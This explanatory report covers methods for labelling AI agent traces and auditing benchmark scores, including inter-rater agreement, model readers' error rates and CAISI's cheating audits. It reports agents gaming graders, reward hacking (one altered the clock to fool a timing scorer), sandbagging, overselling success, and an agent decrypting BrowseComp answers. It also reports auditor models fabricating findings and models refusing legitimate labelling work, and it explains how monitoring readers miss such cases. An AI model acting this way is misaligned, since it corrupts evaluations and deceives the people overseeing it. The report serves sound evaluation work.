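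MAST describes only failures. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) label what an agent does in every thought and action, whether or not the run succeeds. Their codebook, Act-ONOMY, divides 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval and reflecting, into 46 sub-actions and then into 120 narrower categories. In one run, a coding agent concluded that its changes had worked, wrote that it would be prudent to test them, noted that it couldn't run the server, and submitted the changes anyway. Each of these four steps got its own label. None is an error by itself, but together the labels show that the agent skipped a check it had called prudent.

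Gao and colleagues began with six actions from an existing theory of language agents, then compared them with 565 sentences from 20 research papers describing what agents do. The number of actions rose to 13, then fell to 10 as they merged overlapping ones. For a while they also kept an "unclassified" category for items that fit none of the actions.

Two of the researchers tested a late version on sentences they had set aside. After a warm-up batch, their kappa for its 11 actions was only 0.53. They spent about an hour and a half discussing ambiguous definitions and writing boundary rules, which led to the final version with 10 actions. They then used it to label 20 fresh sentences independently, and kappa rose to 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. With so few sentences, 0.87 corresponds to roughly two disagreements, so one more would have lowered it noticeably.

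Labelling real traces was harder. On 90 quotes from traces, agreement between human readers (kappa) was 0.81 for actions, 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for the narrowest categories. The lower agreement may be partly because the codebook came from researchers' descriptions of their agents, which are tidier than what agents write. Someone using Act-ONOMY could reasonably compare how much two agents plan or retrieve, but shouldn't rely on one reader's choice among the 120 narrowest labels.

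### Whether the agent or the task was at fault

Kirgis and colleagues used a codebook to answer a narrower question about τ-bench's 50 airline tasks: when an agent fails, is it the agent's fault? They had runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After looking for suspicious tasks in the way described earlier, they wrote a decision procedure with five steps, which they also gave to two model readers:

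1. Check the mark. If the run passed, stop.
2. Check the airline's written policy. If the agent clearly broke an explicit rule, stop. Where the policy is ambiguous, treat a minor deviation as compliant.
3. Check what the customer asked for. If the agent ignored a core requirement and ambiguity can't explain it, stop.
4. Look for a fault in the task. The answer key may conflict with the policy or with what the tools return, or the request may have several reasonable readings of which the key accepts only one. If there is no such fault, stop.
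5. Label the task as flawed only if the run failed, the agent followed the policy and reasonably served the customer, and the fault from step 4 best explains the failure.

This procedure is much easier to apply consistently than asking "was the failure fair?", because two readers who disagree can find the step where their answers first differed. It checks for the agent's own mistakes first, so if the agent breaks a rule, the reader won't discover a wrong answer key from that run and needs another run of the same task. The procedure also ignores passing runs, so it finds only flaws that lower scores and misses those that let a bad run pass.

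The 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged flawed fall into three groups.

| Kind of flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | A tool for upgrading the cabin changes only the price |

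Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon, who had audited the same tasks, describe one of the policy conflicts in more detail. The airline may give a certificate for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the reservation. The customer wants neither, so the agent shouldn't give one. But the answer key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

### Why the average doubled

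When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 flawed tasks, the models' average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

Part of that rise follows from how they looked for flaws. The two halves of the benchmark are the same size, so if all 50 tasks average 20.8% and the 25 sound ones average 40.0%, the excluded ones must average

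$$2 \times 20.8\% - 40.0\% = 1.6\%.$$

Agents almost never passed the excluded tasks consistently. Removing any 25 tasks with scores that low would have doubled the average, whether the tasks were broken or just very hard. The search for possibly broken tasks began with those that nearly every agent failed, and the five-step procedure considers only failures, so a large rise in the average was likely.

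The flaws may still be real, since models should score near zero on a task with a wrong answer key. But the evidence for the flaws is in the answer keys, policies and tools, and the doubled score adds very little to it.

The 40.0% is the agents' average on the 25 sound tasks. It is not an estimate of what they would score on all 50 if someone repaired the other 25. The overall average would be 40% if the agents did equally well on the repaired tasks, but 20% if none of them could solve any of those tasks. The only way to find out is to repair the tasks and run the agents again. Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of dropping them, and released the result as τ-Bench Verified.

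### Measuring agreement between two audits

Kirgis and colleagues discovered Amazon's audit only after finishing their own, so the two sets of verdicts are independent. They compare as follows:

| | Amazon: flawed | Amazon: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kirgis and colleagues: flawed** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Kirgis and colleagues: sound** | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| **Total** | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The teams gave the same verdict on 41 tasks, or 82%. But two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so 82% makes the agreement look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

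$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each team had handed out its verdicts at random while keeping its own totals. Kirgis and colleagues called 50% of tasks flawed and Amazon called 48% flawed, so they would agree on "flawed" by chance 0.50 × 0.48 = 24% of the time, and on "sound" 0.50 × 0.52 = 26% of the time. That makes $p_e$ 50% and

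$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.64.$$

The teams therefore reached 64% of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 85%. The teams agreed that 20 tasks were flawed, and at least one team flagged 29. If one trusts the two audits equally, the share of flawed tasks is between 40% and 58%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline test, which cites both τ-bench and *SABER*, gives the number of flawed tasks as 24.

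Kirgis and colleagues also published the verdicts of their two model readers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same calculation gives these results:

| Readers compared | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, Amazon | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Amazon, Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 49% | 0.64 |
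| Amazon, GPT-5 | 70% | 49% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 56% | 0.54 |

The two models agreed with each other on 80% of tasks, as often as Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis and colleagues. Their kappa is lower because both models flagged about two thirds of the tasks, so they would have agreed more often by chance. However, these differences in kappa are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure.

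The human–model figures may also slightly overstate agreement. Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after the models had flagged an initial set of tasks, and a person who knows the model's verdict may lean towards it. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding both the automated labels and the researcher's expected result from human readers.

Kappa drops sharply when a label is rare. Suppose two readers each flag 2 traces out of 100, with one trace in common. They agree on 98 traces, but chance alone would produce about 96% agreement, so kappa is only 0.49. For rare behaviours, the number of cases both readers flagged and the number only one flagged are more informative than kappa.

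### What to do about the nine disputed tasks

The right remedy depends on why the teams disagreed, which can't be determined from a kappa of 0.64 alone. Kirgis and colleagues list their verdict on every task beside Amazon's, so readers can look for the causes in the individual disagreements.

Some disagreements are probably oversights. Kirgis and colleagues describe tasks 45 and 46 as having the same flaw, a certificate that the policy doesn't allow, but Amazon flagged only task 46. Unless the tasks differ in a way the short description omits, one of Amazon's two verdicts is a mistake, and rereading both tasks together should settle which. In task 2, Kirgis and colleagues found that a data-type error made the grader reject correct actions. Readers can check this by running the grader on those actions instead of debating it.

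In tasks 13 and 37, the simulated customer, which is itself a language model, departs from its instructions. In task 37, for instance, it cancels the flight instead of asking for a certificate. Kirgis and colleagues counted this as a flaw due to ambiguous instructions, but Amazon flagged neither task. Both positions are defensible, because the customer might follow its instructions in the next run. The codebook needs a rule for whether a fault that appears in some runs makes the whole task flawed. More careful reading won't settle this, because it is again a question about the unit.

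The remaining disputes may need a third reader. Sonnet 4.5 flagged all four of the tasks that Amazon flagged and Kirgis and colleagues didn't, and GPT-5 flagged three of them. Both models flagged too many tasks by either team's standard, so this doesn't prove Amazon right, but it is a good reason to look at those four again. How well the models appear to perform also depends on whose labels are used. Measured against Kirgis and colleagues, 24 of Sonnet 4.5's 33 flags were right, or 73%. If a flag counts as right when either human team agreed with it, 28 were right, or 85%.

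Readers should calculate agreement before they discuss their labels. Discussion can bring two people to complete agreement without making the definitions clearer, and agreement calculated afterwards will then overstate how well the codebook works. When readers add a rule, they also need to apply it to the traces they have already labelled. Gao and colleagues keep a library of ambiguous quotes, each with the agreed label and the rule behind it, so that later readers don't have to repeat the same discussion.

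Readers will still disagree about some categories because they involve taste, such as whether a reply was rude. For these, Dubois and colleagues suggest using several readers and combining their labels, by majority vote or with a statistical model of each reader's tendencies. It seems wise to report the split as well, since a trace that three out of five readers call rude differs from one that all five call rude.

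### When readers agree on the wrong thing

High agreement shows that readers can apply a definition in the same way, but the category's name may still be misleading. Two readers could label every trace with more than 20 searches as "thorough" and get a kappa of 1, although many of those agents may just have been stuck.

Readers can also agree because they share a bias. Gao and colleagues had three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro) label traces with the Act-ONOMY codebook, and the results differ strikingly from those for people:

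| Level | Between people | Between people and models | Between the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 narrowest categories | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.65 |

At the narrowest level, the models agreed with each other far more than they agreed with people or than people agreed among themselves. The models may have followed the written definitions more closely than people did, or they may have picked up similar habits from similar training data. Kappa can't distinguish these explanations. The comparison also favours the models, because their column includes only passages that all three models labelled.

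Models don't always agree on fine distinctions, either. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models received the same final responses, reference answers and failure definitions but gave different causes for failures. The causes would have been harder to identify because the models didn't have the traces.

Testing whether a category is valid requires evidence other than a second reader's labels. For the τ-bench flaws, the best such evidence comes from Sierra, the company that created the benchmark. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sets, and credits many of the corrections to outside audits, especially Amazon's. A benchmark's owner has little reason to accept that its answer keys are wrong unless they are, so the corrections support the category as a whole, though not every one of the 25 verdicts.

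A useful category should also add information that isn't in the score. Kirgis and colleagues applied their persuasion label to 13 of the 25 sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. The airline would have to label real conversations to find out whether the label also predicts how an agent treats real customers, who may be more inventive than simulated ones.

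## Using language models to read traces at scale

A person reading fifty traces a week would need about four years to read 10,000. Evaluators therefore use a *model reader*, a language model instructed to label traces, for most of the reading. It works from the same kind of codebook that people use, so an evaluator with tested definitions has already done much of the preparation. The evaluator still needs to give the model enough evidence to apply the definitions, and to measure how often it applies them incorrectly.

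Two tools are in common use. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces Inspect Scout, open-source software that can run readers over thousands of traces in parallel and includes ready-made readers for refusals and failed commands. Docent, from the research group Transluce, is a tool for analysing agents' behaviour in large collections of traces.

### Seven steps and a reader for refusals

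Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps, and only the last two involve a finished reader. Their example is the set of cybersecurity tasks from the Cybench benchmark on which agents scored lower than expected.

| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Asked whether the evaluation had worked as intended |
| 2. Organize the logs | Put 1,247 complete transcripts from four models into one database |
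| 3. Explore | Read low-scoring runs, noticed refusals and tried a keyword search |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to whether refusals were causing failures |
| 5. Build the reader | Wrote definitions for four categories and tried them on ten traces, then twenty |
| 6. Validate | Compared the reader's labels with a researcher's on 400 samples |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model |

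The researchers switched to a model reader because the keyword search had missed refusals. In the small trials in step 5, the reader sometimes continued the cybersecurity task in the trace instead of labelling it, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that the reader should grade the trace.

After that, the reader agreed with the researcher almost perfectly. Its *F1 score*, an average of precision and recall that is low if either of them is low, was 0.998 for whether a trace contained a refusal. It also chose the same one of the four labels for 99.0% of the samples. (The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in its account of this test, so it's unclear which model earned the scores.)

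Even so, while reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that the definitions missed some agents that gave up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the environment was broken. They added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the reader again. The 0.998 figure was measured with the old definition. Because the validation samples prompted the change, a fair test of the new definition requires fresh traces. Someone also has to check the environment when applying the wider definition, since an agent that calls a task impossible is occasionally right.

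### What the reader needs to see

Dubois and colleagues recommend adding context, such as the intended solution, to a model reader's prompt. The model usually has only what is in that prompt, whereas a person who suspects a shortcut can look up how the task was meant to work.

*BenchShield* (2026) tested a model's ability to detect grading exploits without records from the grader or the computer on which the agent ran. The model received the task description, the agent's trace and the outcome. It missed 65% of the runs that had exploited the grading and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones, for an accuracy of 36.4%. The researchers conclude that the trace alone carries too little information. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reader with no information would be right about half the time on a balanced sample. The model must have relied on misleading signs, perhaps because honest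 agents also explore files and retry failed steps.

Telling a language model how an agent was built can help it locate errors in the agent's traces without helping it notice many more of them. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a single model reader a description of the agent's design, in which one agent managed another that searched. Out of 281 errors, the number the reader placed at the right step rose from 87 to 138, while the number it noticed rose only from 151 to 154.

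A model that reads traces should also have to cite the passage behind each label. Dubois and colleagues found that models sometimes report content that plainly isn't in the trace, and that requiring line numbers or quotations makes this less common. A person can check a cited passage far faster than the whole trace, though a label with a citation can still be wrong. Dubois and colleagues also suggest asking the model for its explanation before its label, which makes a misunderstood definition easier to spot.

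The reader may judge support better from a list of evidence than from the raw trace. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) build an "evidence bank" that records each tool call, its input and its output. The reader then checks every thought against the bank's contents at that point. After the first search in the unsupported lighthouse trace, the bank would hold a page naming Marck as the architect of the lighthouse, and the thought "Ida Marck designed both buildings" would fail the check.

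The bank raised the accuracy of these checks from 89% to 96% for the open model Llama 3.3 70B and from 90% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no difference for o3-mini. The researchers planted the unsupported thoughts themselves, and real ones may be less obvious. Their method also counts anything an agent recalls from training as a hallucination. That suits a reader looking for unsupported answers, but the result is not the share of thoughts that are false.

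### Reading a long trace in pieces

Language models have trouble reading long traces even when the traces contain everything relevant, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on 148 traces in which human annotators had marked 841 errors. The traces came from agents answering GAIA questions and repairing software from SWE-bench. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% when it had to get both the type and the location of an error right.

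One remedy is to use separate readers for different faults, such as calling a tool wrongly or departing from the plan. On 59 GAIA traces held back for testing, Jia and colleagues' readers together detected 95% of the 281 annotated errors and located 86%. TRAIL's single reader detected 55% and located 49%, even with the description of the agent.

Those percentages measure recall, and some specialized readers raised many false alarms. Precision was 88% for the reader that checked tool calls, but 51% for the one that checked whether the agent followed its plan and 37% for the one that judged the plan itself. The reader that judged the plan was also the least consistent across five runs on the same traces. The comparison with the single reader somewhat favours the specialists, because their prompts included worked examples from the other half of the dataset.

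Another remedy is to divide the trace. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) at Deepchecks, which makes evaluation software, tested this in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They had GPT-5.4 read either a whole trace at once or one span at a time, with some further checks on the run as a whole.

| GPT-5.4 on TRAIL | Whole trace at once | Span by span |
|---|---|---|
| Reported errors in a span the annotators marked, GAIA | 29% | 82% |
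| Reported errors in a span the annotators marked, SWE-bench | 7% | 86% |
| Traces too long to read, GAIA | 6% | 0% |
| Traces too long to read, SWE-bench | 23% | 0% |

The whole-trace reader was much better at naming the types of error in a trace than at locating them, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether a trace contains invented facts may not need to split it. These location figures measure how many of the reported errors were in the right place, not how many of the annotated errors the reader found, so they can't be compared with the 86% from Jia and colleagues.

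Reading a trace in pieces can also miss problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one trace, an agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The span-by-span checks caught the invention and a malformed tool call, but not that the searches had returned nothing relevant or that the agent kept repeating calls that failed. The checks on the whole run caught both of those problems but missed the malformed call. Using both kinds of check is more expensive, but neither kind found all of these problems alone.

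No reader could get a perfect location score on TRAIL, because the human labels are inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the agent repeats the same malformed call. The annotators marked the error in the tool's span for two steps and in the model's span for the next two. A reader that always chose the same span would lose marks.

### Two hundred cases in 10,000 traces

A model reader can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the traces it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 traces contain a false confirmation, and the reader flags 98% of these but also 5% of the rest. It will flag 196 of the 200 traces with a false confirmation and 490 of the other 9,800. Only 196 of its 686 flags are right, so its precision is 29%.

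If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the prevalence, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

The rarer the behaviour, the more harmless traces there are to set off false alarms. With the same reader and 10,000 traces:

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

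The lower rows are realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used Docent on 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that the model's developers audited 4,352 traces and confirmed four cases of cheating, all in repeated runs of one task. A reader with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 217 false flags alongside those four.

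A precision of 29% is still useful. Someone who reads the flagged traces will find a true case in every three or four, compared with one in fifty in a random sample. But the 686 flagged traces should not be reported as 686 false confirmations.

A second stage can remove most of the false flags. If another reader with the same error rates checks the 686 and makes its mistakes independently, it will keep 192 true cases and about 25 false ones, for a precision of 89%. Two language models probably won't make independent mistakes, though, since an innocent trace that looks suspicious to one may well look suspicious to the other. The *Occamy-1.0* audit used a stricter final stage. It compared serious flags with the raw tool calls and the grader's records, and confirmed a case only if it could causally link a particular action to manipulation of the evaluation. It left cases with missing evidence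 open for a person to review.

### Estimating a rate from the flags

An evaluator who knows both error rates can estimate the prevalence without checking every flag. The share of traces that the reader flags, $q$, is made up of true and false flags:

$$q = rp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 6.86%. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 1.86%, and dividing by 0.93 gives 2%, the true figure.

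Estimating prevalence from flagged traces works badly for rare behaviour unless the false-alarm rate is known very precisely. If that rate were 4% rather than 5%, the same flags would imply a prevalence of 3.0% rather than 2%, and if it were 6%, they would imply 0.9%. An evaluator who measured the false-alarm rate on 400 harmless traces would know it only to within about two percentage points, which leaves any prevalence from zero to about 4% possible. An error in the recall matters much less. If the recall were 88% rather than 98%, the estimate would rise only to 2.2%. For a behaviour in 20% of traces, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would move the estimate by only about one point.

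The false-alarm rate must also be measured on traces like those the reader will label. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports false alarms separately for agents that failed honestly and agents that succeeded honestly. Suppose a reader wrongly flags 8% of honest failures but only 2% of honest successes. It will flag 3.2% of the runs of an agent that never cheats and fails 20% of its tasks. For an equally honest agent that fails 60%, it will flag 5.6%, so the weaker agent will look less honest only because it fails more often.

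The study found that a more capable reader was better at telling cheating from honest failure. It measured each model's capability by having the model attempt the task itself. Gemini succeeded in nine of ten attempts, an eight-billion-parameter model in two, and a three-billion-parameter model in none. It makes sense that a model that can do the task is better at recognizing an honest attempt at it.

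### Error rates on labelled traces

Measuring error rates requires a large set of traces with trustworthy labels. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, built one called MALT because it was already using model readers and had no good way to test them. MALT contains 10,919 traces from software and research tasks, of which people reviewed 2,690. The model readers looked for *reward hacking*, roughly what this report calls taking shortcuts, and *sandbagging*, when an agent deliberately does worse than it could.

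METR split each trace into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that each included the task, and asked reader models for a score from 0 to 10. It set the flagging threshold so that 5% of harmless runs would exceed it, about as many false alarms as its staff could review during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best readers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

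Some of the misses were obvious. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The agent wrote in a code comment that this was a trick to shrink the measured time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't manipulated the timers. The models reading the traces also rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, which makes it hard to catch a few more cases by accepting a few more false alarms.

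MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, so the 87% is uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way. Most of the sandbagging runs are staged. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove references to the instruction from Claude's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the readers barely affected how well they detected reward hacking, which usually shows in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. METR warns that real sandbagging may look just like the work of a weaker model, in which case no reader could detect it from a single trace.

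METR also warns against treating the frequency of labels in MALT as a base rate. Precision measured on MALT doesn't carry over to other sets of runs either, because it depends on how common reward hacking is. On the 103 reward-hacking runs and the 1,014 runs that people confirmed as harmless, a reader with METR's error rates would have a precision of about 64%. If only 2% of runs contained reward hacking, its precision would be 26%.

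A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest readers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, states that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. METR had reported 87% for its best reader, also GPT-5. The two tests may have used different traces, since METR published only about two thirds of its own, and that could explain the difference.

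OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a prevalence of about 3% would produce that ratio.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the readers are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not feasible where it's important to catch nearly every case. They seem right about catching nearly every case. Their claim about estimation is true of common behaviour, but for behaviour that occurs in 2% of traces, the estimate is only as accurate as the measurement of the false-alarm rate.

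Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. An evaluator should record a refusal as a missing label, because counting it as "nothing found" would lower the apparent rate, probably most for the worst traces.

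### Readers that side with the agent

Some errors by model readers favour particular agents. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that these readers can favour longer outputs, their own outputs, and those of similar models. The size of these effects varies between datasets, so evaluators have to measure them on their own traces.

Even a small preference for related agents can distort a comparison. Suppose two agents each give false confirmations in 2% of runs, and the reader catches 98% of these for both. If the reader wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs by one agent but only 3% of those by an agent related to the reader, the flagged shares will be 6.9% and 4.9%. A leaderboard of flagged shares would then rank the related agent as clearly more honest. To correct for this, people can label a sample of runs from each agent, calculate the reader's error rates for each, and adjust each agent's figure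 using its own rates. Using readers from several developers also helps, because a person can then check the cases on which they disagree. Hiding the agent's name may help less than expected. When METR told its readers which model had produced a trace, their detection of sandbagging didn't change.

A reader can also adopt the agent's point of view. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read over a thousand long traces in an investigation. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that the model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. Such a reader would see "The sources confirm that Marck died in Orsholm" and record the claim as confirmed. An evaluator can make this less likely by having the reader list what the tools returned before it sees the agent's reasoning. *Hacking or Just Failing?* also marks everything the agent wrote as untrusted text, which should make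 the reader less likely to follow an instruction hidden in it.

### Who checks the reader?

People can check a model that reads agents' traces without checking every label it produces. They can label a sample of the traces themselves, count the model's errors on that sample, and use the error rates to estimate its errors on the rest. This can avoid a long chain of models checking other models.

Having people check a sample of the model's labels works only if the sample is random and the checkers don't know how the model labelled it. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers relabelled a tenth of the model's items without seeing its labels. But one of the lists of items wasn't in random order. Five of its seven true cases were in the first 22 rows, so the audited part contained far more of them than a random part would have.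 The researchers report this and accept that the agreement figures for that list aren't representative.

The sample must also include traces that the reader didn't flag, which is the hardest part. In the worked example, 9,314 traces have no flag, and only four of them are true cases. If someone reads 300 of these at random and finds no true cases, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of true cases at 1%, or about 93 missed cases. The reader's recall could then be as low as 68%, even though it is really 98%. Getting a tighter limit this way would require reading thousands of traces.

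Keyword searches, unusual scores and a second model may also help evaluators find cases the reader missed. METR found a few obvious misses by using other methods alongside its readers. A more controlled approach is to test the reader on material with known errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) did this for models that check research papers. Recall rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months, so a year-old test result is a poor guide to how well a current reader performs. The 99% figure is for papers with a single error. The precision figures come from a different model, so they don't show how many false alarms the best reader raised.

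Tests need harmless cases as well as harmful ones. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. Auditors given simple rewards for finding something learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations were more robust, but the researchers still had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare. An evaluator who keeps rewriting a trace-reading model's prompt until it catches every known case could cause the same problem less directly.

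The regress is a problem where people can't tell the right answer either. If an agent sandbags by imitating a weaker model, human reviewers and the reader may both label the trace "honest failure", and the measured error rate will be zero. The reader could also be dishonest, and METR acknowledged that its investigation wasn't robust to that. Evaluators can reduce this risk by drawing the sample for human review only after the reader has finished, so that the reader has no information about which labels people will check. They should also repeat the validation whenever they change the model, because Dubois and colleagues warn that different models can respond differently to the same definitions.

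## Checking whether a benchmark score means what it says

An evaluator with a tested way of finding behaviours in traces can use it to audit the benchmark score itself. Some passes may come from shortcuts, and some failures may have nothing to do with the agent's ability, so both need reading. If $A$ is the recorded accuracy, $s$ the share of passes that shouldn't count, and $f$ the share of failures that would have been passes in a sound test, the corrected accuracy is

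$$A' = A(1-s) + (1-A)f.$$

Suppose a search agent has a recorded accuracy of 60%. If 3% of its passes came from a published answer key, counting those as failures lowers the score by 1.8 percentage points. If 10% of its recorded failures would have been passes without a broken tool or a marking error, restoring them adds 4 points, and the corrected accuracy is 62.2%. Auditing only the passes would have lowered the score to 58.2%, even though the recorded 60% was already too low.

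Both shares usually come from samples, so the correction is uncertain too. If the evaluator estimated them by reading 100 passes and 100 failures, the loss could be 0.4 to 5 points and the gain 2 to 7.

### Passes that came from a shortcut

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the traces of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what an evaluator intends a task to measure and how the task works. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

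The definition doesn't depend on what the model understood or intended. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that a score stops being valid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if no one told the agent the rule. AISI's July 2026 study counted attempts to break the rules, successful or not, so its rates of 8% to 14% aren't comparable with CAISI's.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched for cheating. Three language models scored each trace, with access to the intended solution and the original score. People then checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it. That makes false alarms unlikely, but the models may have missed cases, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

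| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the web for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code or added special cases to satisfy the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

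The first three rates are tiny, but they pool all the models, and the cases weren't spread evenly among them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI lists five models that each attempted 498 tasks once. OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming, which added 1 percentage point to its score. OpenAI's o3 accounted for both cases of reading later code, which added 0.4 points to its score.

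A one-point error from a shortcut is smaller than the chance variation in a score on 498 tasks, which is about four points either way for an agent with 70% accuracy. But running the benchmark more times reduces only the chance variation, not the error from the shortcut. The error also matters more in a comparison between two models, because they may be only a point apart and only one of them may take the shortcut.

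The 4.8% on CVE-Bench has a different pattern. Each task names a known security weakness, and the agent has to use it to cause some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. The scoring program checks only for the effect, so GPT-4o passed in one run by sending the server endless random data until it stopped responding. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks out of 15, so repairing those tasks would probably remove much of the error.

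Unsuccessful cheating was far more common. Every model that CAISI tested for flag guessing on Cybench tried it at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none ever guessed right. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores the tests before running them. Such attempts may be relevant to whether to trust the agent, but they don't inflate its score. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues recommend calculating how common a behaviour is in passes and failures separately before doing anything else with the labels.

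Evaluators can also measure shortcuts without relying on a reader to catch them. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, whose work CAISI cites, built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Evaluators can't use these results to correct an ordinary benchmark score, because an agent may well take an honest route when one is available.

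### Decrypting the answers to BrowseComp

Search agents are especially exposed to solution contamination because they search the web, where benchmark answers are often available. BrowseComp's answers are encrypted to prevent this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how an agent got around the encryption while Anthropic was testing a setup in which one agent delegates searches to others.

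In one case, the model processed about 30 million tokens and made hundreds of failed searches before it wrote that the question might come from a benchmark. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 questions, then identified BrowseComp. It found the decryption method and the key in public code and wrote its own program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't handle the file's format, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

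The agent decrypted the answers to two of the 1,266 questions. It confirmed one with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, the agent looked for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer, so trying to cheat can lower a score as well as raise it.

The Decoder reports that such cases made up 0.87% of questions with several agents and 0.24% with one. These rates correspond to 11 and 3 of the 1,266 questions, which matches the counts of "unintended solutions" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. The counts must therefore include something other than successful decryption, presumably answers that had leaked onto ordinary web pages.

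### Refusals, giving up and missed tool calls

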